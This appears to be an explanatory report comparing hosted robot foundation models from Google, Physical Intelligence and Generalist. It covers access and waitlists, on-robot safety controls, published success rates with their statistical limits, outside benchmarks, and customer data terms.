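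Running the model on the robot is better for catching or tracking fast objects, and for farms, building sites and other places with poor coverage. In 2025, Google DeepMind released a model for such cases that runs entirely on the robot. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes systems that split the work between a large cloud model, which interprets the scene, and a smaller model on the robot, which reacts to the latest images. The cloud model's results describe an earlier scene, so the local model has to correct for what has changed since.

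### What has to stay on the robot

Even with hosted inference, the robot needs its own safety controls. A policy can output a joint angle that the arm can't reach or a movement that would drive the gripper into the table. The local controller has to check every action against limits on position, speed and force, and reject any that exceed them. The protective stop in the averaging tests worked because it was part of the robot and didn't depend on the model.

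The emergency stop must also work without the internet. Pressing the button should stop the motors through the robot's own safety circuit, because a stop command sent through a data centre would arrive late or, during an outage, not at all. If people work within reach of the robot, the sensors that detect them also need a direct connection to the safety circuit.

A lost connection is harder to handle, because the robot still has part of a chunk left to carry out. With the numbers above, that is between 0.34 and 0.84 seconds of movement, depending on when the connection fails. A gripper moving at half a meter a second could travel up to another 42 centimeters without new instructions from the model. The controller could finish the chunk if the area is clear, or slow the robot as soon as a reply is overdue.

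It can then try to reconnect. *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* (Li, 2026), a largely favorable account of the Chinese company Dexmal's hosted service, describes a local program that carries out the model's actions and repeats failed requests. A repeated request should include new camera images, because the towel may have moved during the outage.

Stopping is safe for the towel robot, which can hold its position and keep its grippers closed. A robot holding a pan over a flame would first need to move the pan away, using a routine stored on board. A walking robot would fall if it froze midstride, so its balancing software has to run on the robot, even if a distant model chooses where it walks.

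## Why has Google's best robot model stayed behind a waitlist?

Google doesn't appear to have explained why its best robot model still had a waitlist in December 2026, even though any developer had been able to use its planning model since September 2025. It has given one clear reason for limiting access to a different robot model. In June 2025, when it was "initially" releasing a smaller model to a select group, Google said it wanted feedback and wanted to learn how testers used the model and how safe it was.

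### Who could use each model

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its first two Gemini Robotics models on 12 March 2025. Gemini Robotics is a VLA, like RT-2 before it, and Gemini Robotics-ER is an embodied reasoning model, or planner. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) lists four companies that were testing the planner: Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools. Google was also working with Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo, but did not announce a way for other developers to get the VLA.

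On 24 June 2025, Google released a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, Parada (2025) invited developers to sign up for a "trusted tester program" to use it. The same day, in *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, Graesser and Xia (2025) invited them to join a waitlist for the planner. This seems to be the first time Google used the word "waitlist" for any of these models.

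The planner's waitlist ended after three months, on 25 September 2025, when Google opened version 1.5 to everyone through the Gemini API. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) called it the first Gemini Robotics model "to be made broadly available". The matching VLA went only to "select partners" (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*). Google split access the same way in July 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest VLA as Google's most capable.

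| Date | New VLA | Access to the VLA | Access to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | No sign-up announced; partnership with Apptronik | Selected testers |
| 24 June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Trusted testers, by sign-up | Trusted testers, by waitlist |
| 25 September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Select partners | Any developer, through the Gemini API |
| 30 July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 | Early-access partners, with a waitlist | Any developer, through the Gemini API |
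| 10 November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Robotics partners, with a waitlist | No change found |

The start of the waitlist for the best model is harder to date than the start of the one for the small model. In June 2025 Parada said that Google also offered the full Gemini Robotics model to developers who wanted better results, but didn't explain how to get it. If the tester program covered both models, the wait began on 24 June 2025, almost 16 months before the two startups opened their waitlists. The evidence is firmer for 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports that developers could apply for version 2 through a waitlist, and in August Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page invited visitors to join it.

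The waitlist was still in place on 1 December 2026. By then, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page had replaced the old one, with the same invitation to join. A developer who signed up in June 2025 and never heard back would have been waiting while Google released three new versions of its main VLA.

### A planner and a VLA

In Google's design, the planner decides what the robot should do next and the VLA moves the robot. In September 2025, Parada gave the example of a robot sorting objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. The planner searches the web for the rules, looks at the objects and works out which bin each belongs in. It then gives the VLA one instruction in ordinary language, perhaps to put a banana peel in the compost. The VLA turns this into movements, and the planner checks the result before going on to the next object.

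Since version 1.5, the VLA has been able to do some reasoning of its own by generating a few written thoughts before it moves. To sort laundry by color, it can first work out that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one, then that the red sweater belongs in the black bin, and then that the arm should pull the sweater closer to get a better grip.

Early planners could make the robot wait while they computed its next step. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a newer planner that processes continuous video and can plan the next step while the robot finishes the current one. It can also direct several robots at once, so a humanoid and a pair of fixed arms can work on the same job.

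Physical Intelligence also splits long chores into short instructions, but it presents the result as one system. Google's planner and VLA are separate products, so Google can release one without the other.

### What a developer can build with the planner alone

The planner is most useful on a robot that already has software for moving around and picking things up. In Google's demonstration, it called existing functions on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot to walk and move its arm. Someone asked for popcorn, and Spot fetched it. Hansen and Xu point out that the code is public, so anyone with a Spot could try something similar.

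A developer with a plain robot arm can write a few such functions. Graesser and Xia gave Gemini 2.5, a general model already open to developers, functions that locate an object, suggest a grasp, move a gripper, and open or close it. They asked the model to put a banana in a bowl, and it wrote a short program to lift the banana, move it over the bowl and release it. The bowl's measured height was about 0.7 centimeters, so the model added 3 centimeters and set the release height to 3.7 centimeters. In another answer, it determined that the right arm couldn't reach the bowl and had the left arm bring the bowl closer.

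This works because a banana is easy to pick up and little happens between the grasp and the drop. The program only specifies where the gripper should go, so the developer's own software still has to move the joints, avoid the table and respond if the banana slips.

The planner can also draw a path, but only a rough one. In one of Byrne and Xia's examples, it marks eight points on a photograph to show how the lid of a coffee maker should close. Those points are 16 coordinates on a flat image, with no depth, speed or force. π0 outputs 700 numbers for one second of towel folding. So Google's planner could find the corners of the towel, choose which to pick up first and check whether the fold is finished, but the developer would need a policy from another source to keep the cloth taut while both arms move.

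In a partial exception, Graesser and Xia put ten demonstrations of a task into Gemini 2.5 Flash's input, and a two-armed robot then packed boxes and folded a dress. Generalist's physical prompting uses the same principle, but with one demonstration where Google used ten. Google's work came more than a year earlier and used a model that was open to anyone. But Graesser and Xia don't give a success rate, so it's unclear whether this was a practical method or just a good demo.

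Google also allows developers to connect its planner to another company's VLA. The towel developer could download π0.5, fine-tune it to fold, and use Google's planner to tell it when to start, stop or try again. How well this works depends partly on how well the planner can judge progress from video. Hansen and Xu tested this by dividing tasks into five stages of completion. The planner picked the right stage 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much better at finding the moment when something important happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough to detect that a drawer has closed, but a robot pouring coffee at 50 milliliters a second would be off by about 50 milliliters, which could easily overflow the cup.

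Developers who use the planner are responsible for the robot's safety. Byrne and Xia write that these developers must provide their own emergency stops, collision avoidance and thorough risk assessment, among other things.

### What the restricted models can do

Google's tests in 2025 showed that its small On-Device VLA was weaker than the full Gemini Robotics model, which it kept for partners. After training on fewer than 100 examples of each task, the On-Device model succeeded about 68% of the time on seven tasks, including zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing. The full model reached 80%, and the best rival that could run on a robot reached about 53%.

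Version 2, Google's best VLA when the startups opened their waitlists, could control a whole humanoid. Earlier versions had moved only the upper body, for jobs at a table. Parada describes asking Apptronik's Apollo 2 to put a watering can in a bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to the table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the right place. The model could also control a five-fingered hand with 22 separately moving joints, and Parada's examples of its dexterity include tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag.

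The success rates are less impressive than the examples. Version 2 succeeded 40% of the time at sealing a ziplock bag and 44% at tying a trash bag, according to DeepMind's own figures, reported in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. At 40%, a robot has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵), so it is easy to get a video of a sealed bag. Parada acknowledged that the robots needed to move faster and that Google was still working toward human-level dexterity.

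Google advertised on its page for version 2 that the model could do tasks it hadn't trained on. But Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* quotes Wired as reporting that Google trained the model for the demonstrated tasks, using teleoperation, video and simulation, and that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Both statements can be true if the new tasks are simple or close to familiar ones. A business with a complicated job would probably have to collect data, as it would with Physical Intelligence.

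Google reports that the smaller On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, and has demonstrated this on three very different machines. If each example took a minute, an operator could record 200 in less than half a day.

Version 2.5 is better, but it is hard to tell by how much. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on Google's announcement, describes laboratory tests on more than 200 real-world tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate appear to be relative, so the final rates depend on the baseline. A task that had succeeded 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.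 That is a big improvement, but it doesn't obviously justify the claim of "human-level dexterity" on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page, which was still a goal in July.

At two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. The planner kept track of the work, and version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google reported a 96% success rate.

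凤凰网科技 notes that Google didn't disclose the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the pace of the line. If the robots succeeded 48 times out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. With 480 out of 500, the range would be 94% to 97%. It also isn't clear what counts as a success. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and a container holds ten, the robot would fill a container without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), unless it noticed and fixed its errors.

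The planner might well raise the success rate, since catching failed steps is one of its jobs. Suppose a VLA succeeds on 40% of attempts and the planner allows three tries. If each try is independent and a failed one does no damage, the overall success rate rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³). The Mercedes figure therefore describes the two models working together, and the VLA's success rate on a first attempt could be lower.

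### Google's stated reasons

Parada's explanation in June 2025 was that Google wanted to understand the On-Device model's "usage and safety profile" and gather feedback. A news report from that month, *Google DeepMind's optimized AI model runs directly on robots*, adds that access would go to trusted testers while Google worked to minimize safety risks. This is a sensible reason to start small, because a VLA's mistakes immediately become movements, while the planner's mistakes usually have to pass through functions the developer wrote, which can block dangerous arm movements.

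But safety doesn't fully explain the pattern. In November 2026 Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Google model, resisted 99.5% of them. 凤凰网科技 notes that this score isn't for Gemini Robotics 2.5. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that Google had opened to everyone in July, resisted only 82%. A developer can connect that planner to another company's VLA, and the combination could carry out a harmful instruction without involving Google's VLA.

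Most of the other safety results Google highlights are also about planners. ER 2 did better than its predecessor at obeying safety limits and detecting nearby people. In one test, it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and started it again once the area was clear. Another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a planner refuses to give a VLA unsafe commands, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. An outsider can't learn from these results what is wrong with the VLA, or what it would have to achieve before Google let everyone use it.

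The restriction has also lasted a long time for what Google described as an initial step. On-Device was still limited to early-access partners when its second version came out 13 months later. Google may have found problems that it hasn't disclosed, each new version may have restarted the testing, or Google may not have been in a hurry.

The other part of Google's public account is its "deep research partnerships" with hardware developers, as Google DeepMind describes them. The partners it names are mostly robot makers. Working with them gives Google access to expensive machines like Apollo 2 and to a car factory where it can test them. That is a good reason to work closely with a few companies, but Google mentions the partnerships in describing its research and doesn't give them as a reason for keeping others out.

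### Explanations without direct evidence

Outsiders have had to guess at Google's other reasons. Maginative's *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model* interpreted the tester program as a sign that Google had learned from the "sometimes chaotic rollouts of consumer AI". This is plausible but inferred from Google's behavior.

The cost of supporting customers could also be a factor, because each new kind of robot needs its own adaptation. However, Google had already built much of what it needed to serve outside developers. Testers can use its software kit, the *Gemini Robotics SDK*, to upload robot data and request a fine-tuned model, which are the first two steps of the Pi API's loop. There are no public figures for how much work Google's staff do after someone submits a request, so it is impossible to say whether support costs are the reason access is limited.

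Google might also want to keep its VLA away from competitors, who could test its weaknesses or use its outputs to train their own models. The risk would be larger for On-Device, because the customer runs a copy of it. There is no public evidence that this influenced the decision. Google lets its planner direct rivals' VLAs, which would be a little odd if it were very worried about helping them, though it earns money from the planner's use and may think the revenue justifies the help.

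Google may simply have held the VLA back because it wasn't ready. Version 2 failed to seal a bag six times in ten, and a company that had paid for it would probably complain. But Generalist and Physical Intelligence opened waitlists for models that also often fail on a first attempt. The 96% result, if it holds up, would weaken this explanation for version 2.5, at least for simple picking jobs.

### How this compares with the startups

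*General availability* usually means that anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use a product. Google's VLA, the Pi API and GEN-1.5 are not generally available. Google's planner launched without a waitlist, but only as a preview, a label companies use for products they are still changing.

The waitlists differ mainly in age. On 1 December 2026, Google's tester program was more than 17 months old, and the startups' waitlists had been open for seven weeks. Seven weeks is too short to tell whether Physical Intelligence or Generalist will admit developers quickly. If the startups have admitted only a handful by early 2028, their waitlists will look much like Google's does now.

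Physical Intelligence may admit developers faster than Google, since it had already given early access to fourteen named companies, many of them small. Google's named partners include Boston Dynamics and Mercedes-Benz, and a small company applying through the website has less to offer Google than they do. However, Google may have admitted many other testers without naming them. None of the three companies appears to have published how many developers have applied, how many have been admitted or how long they waited.

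## Which company's approach works better on someone else's robot?

Nobody can say yet, because no published test seems to have compared the newest models from Physical Intelligence, Generalist and Google on the same robot. Generalist's figures suggest that its models need less robot data to learn a new task, while Physical Intelligence has the clearest result on transferring a skill to different robot arms. But each company tested its own model on tasks it chose. The published tests by outsiders cover Physical Intelligence's older models, which anyone can download.

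### Where a comparison is possible

| | Physical Intelligence | Generalist | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Robot recordings, on top of a model trained on web images and text | Mostly recordings of people wearing devices | Not fully disclosed |
| Data for a new task | 5 to over 100 hours for π0; no figure for the latest model | About an hour of robot data for GEN-1; five minutes for short tasks with GEN-1.5 | Fewer than 100 examples per task for the first On-Device model |
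| New body | π0.7 folded shirts on arms for which it had no folding examples | GEN-1 learns the robot and its first task together | A few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples for On-Device 2 |
| Speed at folding a box | About 34 seconds (π0) | 12.1 seconds (GEN-1) | No figure found |
| Recovery from errors | A partner's counts of repeated missed grasps | Videos and descriptions | No counts found |

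The evidence doesn't show which pretraining data is better. Generalist compared GEN-0 with and without pretraining, which shows that recordings of people help, but nobody has trained the same model on an equal amount of robot data. How closely the data matches a customer's own robot probably matters more to that customer. Generalist's recordings come from two-fingered pincers, so they may be less useful for a robot with suction cups.

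Generalist has the better figures for learning a new task, but the two companies tested different tasks. Physical Intelligence's figures come from a 2024 model, and that model's longest tasks were far more complex than the six-second tasks GEN-1.5 learned from five minutes of recordings. GEN-1 may also have been trained on many hours of human recordings in addition to its hour of robot data.

The two companies tested different things when they moved their models to new robots. π0.7 did a new job on arms it had used before, while GEN-1 learned to use an unfamiliar robot from about an hour of data. Neither result is much help to a customer whose robot is new to the model and who has no recordings yet.

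Speed is the only point of direct comparison. GEN-1 and π0 folded identical boxes, and GEN-1 was clearly faster. Generalist says π\*0.6 took about as long as π0, though with a different box. But Generalist chose when to start and stop the clock, and seems to have taken Physical Intelligence's times from published videos. Physical Intelligence has since reported that π0.7 folds boxes faster than π\*0.6, so the gap may have narrowed.

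There is no such comparison for recovery. Weave, the laundry company that uses π0.6, counts how often its robots miss a grasp at least twice in a row, per load of laundry. This is useful because a single miss wastes only a second or two, but repeated misses may mean the robot is stuck. Generalist has shown impressive recoveries on video but hasn't published how often its robots fail to recover. It warns that skills learned from a single prompt are "more brittle" than fine-tuned ones. A fair test would require disturbing both companies' robots in the same way, many times.

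### One robot, four success rates

Suppose a robot folds 100 shirts in 100 minutes. It gets 90 right on the first try and fixes six more by itself, and a remote operator spends 30 seconds fixing each of the other four. The robot's first-try success rate is 90%, its success rate without help is 96%, and its autonomy rate by time is 98%. The laundry could also report a 100% success rate, because every shirt ends up folded.

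Weave reports a share of time, while Generalist reports a success rate. The 96.4% autonomy of Ultra's warehouse robot is also hard to compare with GEN-1's 99%, because Ultra's figure comes from a full shift of customers' orders, with a person on call, while GEN-1's comes from a task that Generalist set up itself.

The standard for a finished task varies too. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated household tests in which a robot passes the "open" task by opening a drawer or door 15% of the way. For a drawer that slides out 40 centimeters, that is 6 centimeters, which may be too little to get anything out. To pass "pick", the robot has to lift an object one centimeter. π0.7's shirt folding counted as a success only if the shirt received full marks for both the folds and the finish. Generalist acknowledges that the definition of success is "ultimately user-defined".

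Two robots can also pass the same test in very different ways. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboEval* that a simple count of successes hides differences in how well robots move and how they fail. A robot that sets a glass down gently and one that bangs it on the table both score one success, as long as the glass doesn't break.

Results also depend on the reset, the work of putting everything back before the next attempt. A robot has a much easier job if someone lays each towel flat with its corners showing than if the towels come out of a dryer in a heap. Generalist's GEN-1 announcement doesn't describe how each box or vacuum got to its starting position. The robots also differ, so two companies that agreed on a towel, a fold and a scoring sheet still wouldn't be testing quite the same thing.

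### What a clean run proves

Generalist hasn't published how many attempts are behind GEN-1's 99%. Suppose it was one failure in 100. The 95% interval for the true success rate would then run from about 94.6% to 99.97%. The lower end is the success rate *p* at which a robot would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this well:

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*⁹⁹(1 − *p*) = 0.025

Here *p*¹⁰⁰ is the chance of no failures, and 100*p*⁹⁹(1 − *p*) is the chance of exactly one. The upper end is the success rate at which the robot would have only a 2.5% chance of failing at all in 100 attempts. For a robot that folds 300 boxes an hour, the interval ranges from 16 failures an hour to less than one in a ten-hour shift.

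A run without failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. A robot that fails 1.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 200 times in a row, so 200 clean attempts can't rule out that rate. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run. GEN-1's run of more than 1,800 blocks is much stronger evidence, because it would put the failure rate below about 0.17%.

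That reasoning assumes the company didn't pick its best run. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would succeed on 200 attempts in a row only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Generalist reports both a 99% success rate and a run of 200 for folding boxes. Either the true rate is somewhat above 99%, or Generalist was lucky, or the run was the best of several. If it was the best of several, the 1.5% limit doesn't hold.

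Long jobs need much higher reliability at each step than short ones. If a job has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes the whole job about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), assuming it can't fix its mistakes. A company that scores each step separately can therefore report 99% for a robot that fails about one job in ten.

Comparing two good models takes even more attempts. A tester needs about 760 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 99% and 97%. At a minute per attempt, that is more than 25 hours of robot time for both. Detecting a difference between 60% and 80% takes only about 80 attempts with each.

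All these calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they rarely are. Two hundred boxes folded in one afternoon share the same table, lighting and batch of cardboard. A customer would learn more from 20 boxes folded in each of ten workshops, because its own workshop will differ from the company's in ways that a test in one place doesn't cover.

### Blind tests on real arms

The best-designed outside comparison is *RoboArena* (2025), by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues. Evaluators at seven universities tested models on real robots with the same setup, called DROID, which has a single arm mounted on a movable table and fitted with a two-fingered gripper. For each comparison, a central server picked two models at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, ran one model, put the objects back and ran the other. The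 evaluator then scored each model's progress from 0 to 100, picked a winner and explained the choice.

To turn these choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each robot model an ability score *θ*. The chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ*A − *θ*B))

A model with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. But this scoring method treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. If models A and B each succeed at an easy task 95% of the time, the chance that A succeeds and B fails is under 5%, so the task reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore also estimated how hard each type of task was and how well each model suited it, which produced a more accurate ranking.

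The study compared seven models in 612 paired tests. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as text-like symbols, ranked first, ahead of the ordinary π0, which uses flow matching. The paired tests matched the full results better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per model, though they had some advantage because the full results came from the same tasks. The result is still a reason for caution about company tests, which often use fewer than 17 tasks.

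RoboArena isn't completely independent of Physical Intelligence. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, two of the company's founders, are among the paper's authors, and all seven models started from either π0 or PaliGemma, a Google model that takes in images and text. The blind design makes favoritism difficult, but itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that after the project opened to outside teams, some volunteered to evaluate models but often left assigned tests unfinished. That can distort the results if people tend to abandon tests that are going badly for their own model. The leaderboard now marks models that have had few tests.

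*RoboDojo* (2026) takes the opposite approach and standardizes the robots, the resets and the procedure. Teams connect to the robots remotely, and the project has evaluated 30 models. Fixed conditions make it easier to tell why one model beat another, which is hard when every evaluator invents a new scene. But RoboArena's varied scenes are closer to what a robot would encounter with a new customer.

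### Thousands of attempts in simulation

Much of the outside evidence comes from simulators because tests on real robots are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues built MolmoSpaces, which has more than 230,000 virtual indoor scenes and 2,000 test cases for each task. They tested versions of π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 that were trained on DROID recordings but not on the tests. Simulated scores for picking, opening and closing correlated closely with real-world scores (R = 0.96).

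π0.5's overall score on MolmoSpaces is 20.5%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, reports 30.8% for its own version of π0.5, which is 60% smaller. It is odd for a model to improve when someone removes more than half of it, so Multiverse presumably trained it further. A customer may therefore get quite different results from two models that share the name π0.5.

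NVIDIA runs a separate simulated test, RoboLab, with 120 tasks. The table combines RoboLab results with MolmoSpaces scores from two Wizwand listings, *Open on MolmoSpace* and *Close on MolmoSpace*. MolmoAct 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also created MolmoSpaces.

| Model | MolmoSpaces, opening | MolmoSpaces, closing | RoboLab, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.7% | 65.1% | 28.0% |
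| π0-FAST | Not listed | Not listed | 15.5% |
| π0 | 11.0% | 53.1% | 5.0% |
| MolmoAct 2 | 9.5% | 70.8% | Not listed |

π0.5 clearly improved on π0. But MolmoAct 2 was the best of the listed models at closing things and the worst at opening them, so a test with only one of these tasks would have given a misleading ranking. Kim and colleagues also found that a slightly different instruction or starting position could greatly reduce some models' success, especially the older ones'. A customer who mounts the arm at another angle, or words the instruction differently, could have the same trouble.

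π0.5 has also lost ground to newer systems. It was in second place on RoboLab when itcanthink wrote about the leaderboard, but by early December 2026 it was tied for 11th. The top entry, AMP1, which NVIDIA classes as a language-model agent, succeeded on 86.0% of its attempts. It also takes in depth measurements, which π0.5 doesn't use. π0.5's 28.0% comes from 1,200 attempts, so chance alone is unlikely to have moved it by more than about three percentage points.

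These scores are far below the companies' 80% and 99%, mostly because they are *zero-shot* results, meaning that the model got no examples of the tasks. A Pi API customer would fine-tune the model first. The simulator results show how much fine-tuning would need to improve the model, but not which company's model would learn the customer's task best. NVIDIA also points out that many simulated tests use the same kind of scenes as the training data, which makes them easier. Company tests on the robots that supplied the recordings may be easier for a similar reason.

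### Tests that someone paid for or took part in

Ai2 (2026) hired the company Cortex AI to test MolmoAct 2 on real two-armed robots. MolmoAct 2 came first on seven of eight tasks, ahead of four other models including π0.5. The result is useful, but the tester wasn't fully independent, because people from Cortex AI are among the model's listed authors. MolmoAct 2 had also trained on more than 700 hours of recordings from YAM, a two-armed robot. If Cortex AI used the same arms, MolmoAct 2 had the advantage over π0.5 of working on a familiar robot.

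Robocurve is a startup founded to provide independent tests. Its founders complain on Y Combinator's *Robocurve* page that robot evaluation barely exists as a field and that labs test their models in-house. The company publishes its testing software, Inspect Robots, so that others can use it on their own robots.

Robocurve has also tried Dream-1, the hosted model from Dream Labs. Dream Labs names Robocurve among the partners and beta testers in its launch material and shows clips from Robocurve's San Francisco site, including one of a robot asked to stand three bottles upright. The launch material gives no success rate for these tests, and Robocurve doesn't appear to have published one, so the clips don't show how reliably Dream-1 works on someone else's robot.

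### The models that outsiders haven't tested

No published outside test appears to include GEN-0, GEN-1, GEN-1.5, π\*0.6, π0.7 or Google's Gemini Robotics VLAs. RoboLab's leaderboard, which had 21 entries in early December 2026, lists none of them. Weave and Ultra measured π0.6 on their own robots, and Ultra's charts include error bars, which most company results lack. But both were partners of Physical Intelligence, which published their accounts.

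Google's planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is available to any developer and has a small part in MolmoSpaces. Kim and colleagues had it mark the point where the gripper should make contact, while another model controlled all the movements. The scores therefore measure the two models' combined performance.

The pattern almost exactly matches which models outsiders can access. Physical Intelligence released π0's parameters along with versions for common research robots, including DROID, so a university could test it without asking anyone. This helps explain why π0.5 still appears in so many comparisons, although itcanthink partly credits the tens of thousands of hours of robot data behind it. Physical Intelligence therefore has the most outside evidence and also the most published failures. The lack of a published 28% score for GEN-1.5 doesn't mean it is more reliable than π0.5.

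### Would API access settle it?

API access could help a lot in answering this question. Li observes that people used to judge a robot model by what it did in its launch video. With an API, customers can try the model on their own objects, such as towels. RoboArena already lets teams host their own models, so evaluators can test a private model without getting a copy. Someone with access to the Pi API could upload the public DROID recordings, fine-tune the company's latest model and enter it in RoboArena against π0.5, if the service accepts the data and the company permits it. Atreya and colleagues found that network delay made little difference for tasks where nothing moves by itself.

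GEN-1.5 would be harder to evaluate in RoboArena. The evaluators write an instruction but don't record a demonstration, so they couldn't use physical prompting without changing the procedure. Google's VLA would need a partner willing to enter it.

A company with access to both services could run a private comparison in a day. It would give both providers the same recordings, have a colleague hide which model was running, and randomize the order. With 80 two-minute attempts per model, the test would take a little over five hours and would probably detect a difference as large as 60% versus 80% in success rates. The company should record the date and model version, because the model behind the Pi API will keep changing.

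The public would learn from such tests only if customers published the results. Neither Physical Intelligence nor Generalist appears to have published terms on whether customers can do so, and the contracts with early users aren't public. Restrictions would not be unusual, since some database companies have long prohibited customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Even customers who are free to publish may choose not to, because a warehouse operator that has found the better model has little reason to tell its competitors.

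## Why open access now, and who offers it without a waitlist?

Physical Intelligence says it opened its models because it wants to learn from how other companies use them and can't build every robot application itself. Both reasons are believable, though the launch also helped it attract investors. Developers who don't want to wait can use Dream Labs, which has offered a hosted model from $3 an hour since 19 October 2026, or Dexmal, a Chinese company that trains and hosts models for its customers. Anyone can also download Physical Intelligence's older models.

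### Less data for each robot

Li attributes the timing partly to better models, some of which can now transfer to new robots and tasks. Without that ability, customers would have to train the model almost from scratch, and the provider would be doing little more than renting out computers.

The published figures fit this explanation. When Physical Intelligence released π0's parameters in February 2025, it had found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough for a variety of tasks. A year later, the team that later founded Dream Labs trained an earlier model, DreamZero, on 30 minutes of recordings from a YAM, a two-armed robot. The robot could then do tasks it had never been shown. GEN-1.5 needed only five minutes of recordings for a short task. But each developer chose its own tasks, so some of the drop may be due to easier tasks.

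Easier adaptation made an API more useful, but it doesn't explain why the waitlists opened in October 2026, because developers could already adapt π0 with a few hours of data 20 months earlier. Physical Intelligence released π0 then as a download instead of a hosted service, and warned that it "may or may not work for you". That warning is acceptable for a free experiment but not for a product, so the company may also have been waiting for its models to become more reliable.

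Li's other technical reason is that robot models are outgrowing the computers a robot can carry, so more of the computation has to move to a server. But Physical Intelligence published its method for smoothly joining action chunks in 2025, so this doesn't explain the timing either.

### What the provider learns

Physical Intelligence writes that seeing its models' limitations in real applications will help it make the next generation more broadly applicable. An API is better for this than a download because the camera images and the model's movements pass through the company's own servers. If a robot kept missing the same grasp, the company could find out even if the customer never complained, provided the contract allowed it to look. After releasing π0 for download, the company had to ask users to send feedback by email or through GitHub.

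The best evidence that customers' recordings are valuable comes from Weave and Ultra, whose robots improved after their recordings were added to the shared model's training data. But Physical Intelligence published results only for each company's recordings on its own robots. Nobody has shown that recordings from a laundry improve robots in a warehouse, and each new customer would improve the service for the others only if recordings helped across businesses in this way.

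Customers could still supply a substantial amount of data. If 100 of them each uploaded 20 hours, Physical Intelligence would have 2,000 hours, a fifth of what it recorded itself for π0, and the data would come from many more workplaces. Generalist needs extra hours less, because people wearing its devices were already recording more than 10,000 hours a week in 2025. It would gain more from seeing its models fail on unfamiliar robots. Generalist gives no reason for expanding access in its waitlist notice, but its June 2026 *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI* described a cycle in which better models do more useful work and "data from real businesses" improves the next models.

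Physical Intelligence's other reason is that there are too many tasks for one company. It writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company". This is hard to dispute, since a company that is good at training models doesn't necessarily know how to run a building site or an operating theater. Physical Intelligence could also reach those industries through partnerships, as it did with Actor's wheel loader, but an API could let it serve many more customers without assigning engineers to each one. That depends on how much help customers need, and Sacra lists engineering support for different hardware among the company's continuing costs.

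### Who may use the recordings?

Neither Physical Intelligence nor Generalist has published data terms, so customers have to rely on their contracts. Sacra points out that releasing open models doesn't automatically give Physical Intelligence a right to customers' training data.

Training the shared model is probably the provider's most valuable use of a customer's recordings and the hardest to undo. When a customer leaves, the provider can delete the files, but it can't easily remove what the model has learned from them.

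The contract should also cover the images that the robot sends while it works. A customer might upload 20 hours of demonstrations, but a robot that works 2,000 hours a year sends the provider 100 times as much in that year. A laundry may be happy to share these images in return for a better model, and Weave's results suggest it should be, but a manufacturer with a secret process probably won't be.

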